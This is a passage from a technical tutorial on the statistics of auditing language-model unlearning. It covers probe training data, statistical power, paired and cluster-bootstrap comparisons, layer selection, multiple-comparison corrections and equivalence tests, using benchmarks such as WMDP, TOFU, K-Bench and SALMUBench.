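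### Too few questions to train on

A small question set also limits what the probe can learn. With 4,096 inputs and only 636 training questions, a letter probe on Zephyr-7B almost always has infinitely many sets of weights that fit its training half perfectly. Most of them rely on chance patterns in that half and do badly on new questions. The probe can therefore score near chance even when the hidden state contains the answer.

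A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Take a two-way probe that separates right answers from wrong ones, and suppose the two kinds lie at $+a$ and $-a$ along one direction of the hidden state. All $d$ coordinates also carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probe estimates the direction from the difference between the average hidden states of the two kinds. With $n$ training examples, its accuracy on new ones is about

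$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $d/n$ is the noise that the probe has mistaken for signal. For $d = 4{,}096$:

| Training examples | Accuracy with a strong signal ($a=1$) | With a weak signal ($a=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| 636 | 64.3% | 51.4% |
| 6,360 | 78.2% | 54.2% |
| unlimited | 84.1% | 61.8% |

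With 636 examples, a signal that could support 62% accuracy gives 51.4%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish with a test half of this size. Real hidden states are probably easier to work with, because most of their variation usually lies along far fewer directions, and a penalty on large weights also helps. But the row for 20 examples is relevant to TOFU, because half of its smallest forget set is 20 questions. If that set is split by author, the probe would train on one author and be tested on the other.

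A larger training set leaves fewer questions for testing. A 90–10 split of WMDP-Bio gives 1,146 training questions but only 127 test questions, with a half-width of 7.5 points. With *cross-validation*, the auditor can still test on all 1,273 questions by making ten such splits, each with a different tenth of the questions held out, and pooling the results. The half-width is then 2.4 points, though the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the ten probes share most of their training data.

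The auditor can't tell from any of this whether the probe had enough data for the model at hand. Checking that requires running the probe on the base model as a *positive control*, with the same questions, splits, layers and penalty.

The control has a known target accuracy at the last layer. The base model's output matrix computes letter scores as weighted sums of that layer's hidden state, so a linear probe with the right weights would match the model's own accuracy, which is 63.7% for Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio. If a trained probe reached only 40% there, the gap of about 24 points would come from the probe's training, and a score of 25% on the unlearned model would be weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

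The control is more informative with a *learning curve*, a plot of test accuracy against the number of training questions. The auditor trains probes on 80, 160, 320 and 636 questions for both the base and the unlearned model. If the base model's curve levels off near 60% by 320 questions while the unlearned model's stays flat at 25%, a lack of data is unlikely to explain the difference. If the base model's curve is still climbing at 636, the probe needs more data even when the knowledge is intact.

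A good result on the base model shows only that the probe can find knowledge at full strength. Unlearning may have left a weaker trace, and in the example above the weak signal took far more data to detect than the strong one. An auditor can look for the weakest knowledge the probe can detect by saving copies of the model when its accuracy falls to 50%, 40% and 35% during unlearning, and probing each copy. If the probe drops to chance while the model still answers 40% of the questions correctly, a score at chance on the final model can't rule out a similar amount of knowledge.

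## Comparing unlearning methods and claiming that nothing is left

To show that one unlearning method removed more knowledge than another, or that a method left nothing behind, a researcher needs more test questions than most audits have. Showing that nothing is left also requires a different kind of test, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

### How many questions it takes to rank two methods

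The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while keeping false alarms at 5%. If two probes have true accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, and each answers its own sample of $n$ questions, this takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

questions per method. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power.

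Telling 25% from 30% takes about 1,250 questions per method, roughly twice the 637 in half of WMDP-Bio. With 637 questions, the power is about 52%, so an auditor would miss a real five-point difference nearly half of the time. The table shows how high a second probe's true accuracy must be for a test with 80% power to tell it from 25%.

| Test questions per method | Where the number comes from | Accuracy that can be told from 25% |
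|---|---|---|
| 40 | smallest TOFU forget set | 54% |
| 200 | middle TOFU forget set | 38% |
| 400 | largest TOFU forget set | 34% |
| 637 | half of WMDP-Bio | 32% |
| 994 | half of WMDP-Cyber | 31% |

These figures assume independent questions, so they are too optimistic for TOFU, where 20 questions share an author.

Low power also distorts the differences that reach significance. Suppose the true accuracies are 28% and 31%. With 637 questions per method, an observed gap must be about 5 points or more to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction overstates the true gap by at least two thirds. The probe with the lower true accuracy would score higher about 12% of the time.

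### Using the same questions for both methods

Auditors normally give both probes the same test questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Here is an invented result on 636 shared questions.

| | Right under method B | Wrong under method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under method A | 118 | 60 |
| Wrong under method A | 80 | 378 |

The probe gets 178 questions right under method A (28.0%) and 198 under method B (31.1%), a difference of 3.1 points. *McNemar's test* ignores the 496 questions on which the two results agree. If the methods were equally good, each of the other 140 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The test compares the two counts:

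$$z = \frac{80-60}{\sqrt{80+60}} = 1.69,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.09. (Exact coin-toss probabilities give 0.11.) An auditor who treated the two sets of answers as independent samples would get about 0.22. The paired test does better because a batch of easy questions helps both probes and cancels out of the difference. Even so, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 6.8 points, so this result can't rank the methods.

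Pairing helps more when the probes tend to succeed on the same questions. If both guess at random and independently, they will disagree on about 239 of the 636 questions, and the paired test is no more precise than the unpaired one. If they disagree on only 22%, as in the example, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 690 shared questions, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,900, more than WMDP-Bio contains. Nobody can run the paired test from two published accuracies, so an audit should release each probe's score on every question.

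When questions come in groups, an auditor can keep the pairing and resample whole groups, a procedure called a *cluster bootstrap*. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* to compare systems that remember a user's conversations and should delete facts on request. Their 1,742 questions concern only 50 synthetic dialogues, so they draw 50 dialogues at random with replacement, recompute the scores and repeat this 10,000 times, using the same draws for both systems in a comparison.

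With one language model, the top two systems scored 31.0 and 28.5, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to 7.6 points. The half-width is 5.0 points, compared with about 6.7 if the two systems' separate intervals are combined as though they were independent. Xie and colleagues conclude that neighbouring ranks are "often indistinguishable". They also describe the top two as tied, which is a little too strong because the true gap could be as large as 7.6 points. The leader was clearly ahead of SimpleMem, another memory system, by 14.5 points, with an interval from 9.5 to 19.8.

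### When repeated runs are not new evidence

McNemar's test needs independent pairs, and rerunning the same questions may not provide them. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent (a language model that can search and use tools) still reveals personal facts after unlearning. They count a leak if the fact appears anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool use or answers. For their main comparisons, they ask 200 queries under each of three random seeds and pool the results into 600 pairs, each with one result from before unlearning and one from after.

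These pairs are mostly independent if each seed draws new queries from the pool of 800 people, although some people are drawn more than once. If the seeds repeat the same 200 queries, the pairs provide much less information, because the agent always picks the most likely next token and would tend to give the same answers again.

Suppose that unlearning stops 20 leaks and causes 10 new ones among 200 queries. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.10. Counting each result three times raises the counts to 60 and 30 and lowers the p-value to 0.002 without adding evidence. Averaging the three results for each query before comparing queries avoids this problem.

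The largest effects in *K-Bench* would hold either way. The embedding-corruption method of Liu and colleagues, with a perfect detector for forget-set queries, cut leaks from 68.2% to 0.3% when the facts were in the model's weights. The smaller effect of random noise, which Yu and colleagues included as a control, deserves more suspicion. Noise lowered leaks from 60.2% to 56.8% when the agent looked up the facts in text passages, with a p-value of 0.02 after correction for multiple tests. Yu and colleagues don't count this as forgetting, because they also require leaks to fall by at least half. A minimum effect size like this is useful in any audit, since a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter.

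Their leaderboard of 20 published methods uses one seed and 200 forget-set queries per model. It ranks methods by a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting, retained knowledge and whether the agent still works. On Mistral-7B, RMU leads with 0.726 and the next method has 0.722. One forget-set query can change the score by up to 0.005, which is more than RMU's lead of 0.004. Other methods lead on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, so even a reliable lead on one model would be limited evidence that a method is better in general.

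### Choosing the best layer

Probing every layer gives an auditor many chances to find a high score. Suppose that none of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers holds any knowledge, and that their accuracies on 636 questions vary independently around 25%, with a standard error of 1.72 points. The highest of 32 independent normal values lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer would be expected to score

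$$25 + 2.07\times 1.72 \approx 28.6\%.$$

An accuracy of 28% would then be slightly lower than luck alone usually produces. The best layer would have to reach about 30.1% to be significant at the 5% level, whereas a layer chosen in advance would need only about 27.8%.

Real layers aren't independent. Their probe accuracies tend to rise and fall together because each layer builds on the one before and all the probes are tested on the same questions. If the 32 layers behaved like five independent ones, the expected best score would be 27.0%. No simple formula gives the expected best score for a particular model, but an auditor can estimate it as Rupa and Andy did, by repeating the whole search with shuffled labels (say, 1,000 times) and recording only the highest accuracy each time.

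The p-value is the share of searches, including the real one, whose best score is at least as high as the real search's. Using the same shuffled letters at every layer preserves the resemblance between layers. If the auditor also tried several token positions or weight penalties, each repeat has to include those choices. For 32 layers this takes 32,000 probes, which is feasible because the auditor needs to compute the hidden states only once and linear probes take little compute to train.

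Alternatively, the auditor could set aside 127 of the training questions, pick the layer that does best on them, and use the test half only once. The test accuracy then needs no correction for the search. But accuracy on 127 questions has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the auditor may pick a poor layer and miss knowledge in another one. This risk seriously weakens a claim that no knowledge survived, but it matters little if the probe finds surviving knowledge in the chosen layer. Picking the base model's best layer is less noisy, but unlearning may have left knowledge readable in a different layer.

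Comparisons between methods have the same problem. If an auditor picks the layer where two methods differ most, two models with no knowledge would differ there by 5 to 6 points on average, assuming that all layers and both probes are independent. An auditor should fix the layer before comparing the methods, or repeat the search for the largest gap when computing the null distribution.

### Correcting for many comparisons

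Twenty methods make 190 pairs. If all the methods were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce nine or ten significant differences on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false positives to 5%. With 190 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.00026, and few differences between probe accuracies are large enough to meet that threshold.

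The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which Yu and colleagues use, is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at 5%. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\times 0.05.$$

That result and all those before it count as significant. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

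Several results that point the same way can also look like stronger evidence than they are. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) extends unlearning from the listed forget examples to related ones, such as other facts about the same person. It measures leakage as how often a model's reply comes close to the forgotten answer. The method leaked less than the same method without the extension in all 21 combinations of deletion task and prompt type. If these were 21 independent coin tosses, the probability of such a result would be about one in two million.

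But the different prompts for one deletion task test the same trained models, so a lucky training run could improve many of the results at once. The average reductions for the three tasks, which range from 22.6 to 45.9 points, are probably too large for luck to explain entirely. To find out how much the gain varies, someone would have to train both versions again with other seeds, because adding more prompts wouldn't show this.

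Corrections for multiple comparisons protect against claiming a difference that isn't there, but they can do harm when the auditor hopes to find no difference. An auditor who applies a Bonferroni correction across 32 layers and treats every non-significant layer as clean has made the audit easier to pass.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. If a probe's true accuracy is 35% and the auditor tests it on 40 independent questions, then about two times in three the result will not differ significantly from 25%. If a non-significant result counts as success, an unlearning method is most likely to succeed on the smallest test set.

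Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) use this standard in *SALMUBench*, a benchmark for CLIP models, which match images with text. They trained an original model on captions that link invented people to private facts, and a clean reference model without those captions. An unlearned model should match the reference on the forgotten facts and the original on everything else, and they call a non-significant difference the "ideal outcome" in every test. Neither SALMUBench nor the three other papers train letter probes, so only the statistical reasoning applies to a probe audit.

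How much a non-significant difference tells us depends on the size of the test. Two of the unlearned models did not differ significantly from the original on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test with 50,000 images. A test that large would probably have detected a change of more than about 0.6 points, so the result is good evidence that accuracy stayed similar.

The comparison of real and synthetic portraits is much weaker. It used 100 images of each kind and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below a given score. At that sample size, a gap has to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant. The gap was 17 points on the model trained with the private captions, and Selvas-Sala and colleagues call the two groups "statistically indistinguishable", though they acknowledge that the small sample limits the power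 of the test.

Large samples create the opposite problem. One SALMUBench measure trains a classifier on the model's similarity scores to tell correct image-caption pairs from shuffled ones. The clean reference scored 60.2%, and an independent model trained on different web data scored 63.2%, though neither had seen the private captions. With a few thousand test pairs, that 3-point gap would be significant, so a model that never held the information could fail the standard. Selvas-Sala and colleagues treat the two models as close enough to represent the same clean state, which suggests that they need a stated tolerance more than a p-value.

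### Equivalence tests

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first states a margin, the largest departure from the floor that would be acceptable, and assumes that the true accuracy lies outside it until the data show otherwise. With a floor $c$ and a margin $\delta$, the audit passes only if

$$\hat{p}-1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > c-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{p}+1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < c+\delta.$$

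These are two one-sided tests at the 5% level, so the 90% interval must lie inside the margin. The lower limit is useful because a score far below chance can come from a reversed readout.

With a floor of 25% and a margin of 5 points, the interval has to fit between 20% and 30%. The ordinary test below checks whether the accuracy differs from 25%.

| Result | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
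|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 200 questions | 19.96% to 30.04% | not significant | just fails |
| 25% of 636 questions | 22.2% to 27.8% | not significant | passes |
| 28% of 636 questions | 25.1% to 30.9% | not significant (p ≈ 0.08) | fails |
| 27% of 5,000 questions | 26.0% to 28.0% | significant (p ≈ 0.001) | passes |

In the first row, the observed accuracy is exactly at chance, but the half-width of 5.04 points is slightly too large. With 636 questions, it shrinks to 2.8 points. The third result neither establishes that knowledge remains nor rules out an accuracy above 30%. In the last row, something other than blind guessing very probably explains the accuracy, but the effect is below the limit the auditor had agreed to tolerate.

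The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the results, and justify it. If a probe can read every answer the model knows and guesses the rest, an accuracy of 30% means the model knows $0.05/0.75$, or one in fifteen, of the questions, which is about 85 questions on WMDP-Bio. Some people would reject a 5-point margin for knowledge about biological weapons, but a smaller one requires more questions. For a model whose true accuracy is exactly 25%, an 80% chance of passing takes about 640 questions with a 5-point margin and 1,800 with a 3-point margin. A 2-point margin takes about 4,000, more than WMDP contains.

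The margin also has to be centered on the right floor. If the floor is a retrained reference's measured score, the auditor should test the difference between the two models, to account for the uncertainty in the reference's score. With 636 questions and independent results near 25%, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 4.0 points either side of the estimate. With 200 questions it extends 7.1 points, so even two models with identical scores would fail a test with a 5-point margin.

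A claim that *no* layer holds readable knowledge requires every layer to pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure defeats the claim, but it is hard to satisfy. With 636 questions, and considering only the upper limit of 30%, a layer that is truly at chance stays under the limit about 89% of the time, and 32 independent layers all stay under it only about 2% of the time. Correlation between real layers improves these odds, as does a larger test set. If cross-validation lets the auditor use all 1,273 questions, the chance that all 32 independent layers stay under the limit rises to about 78%.
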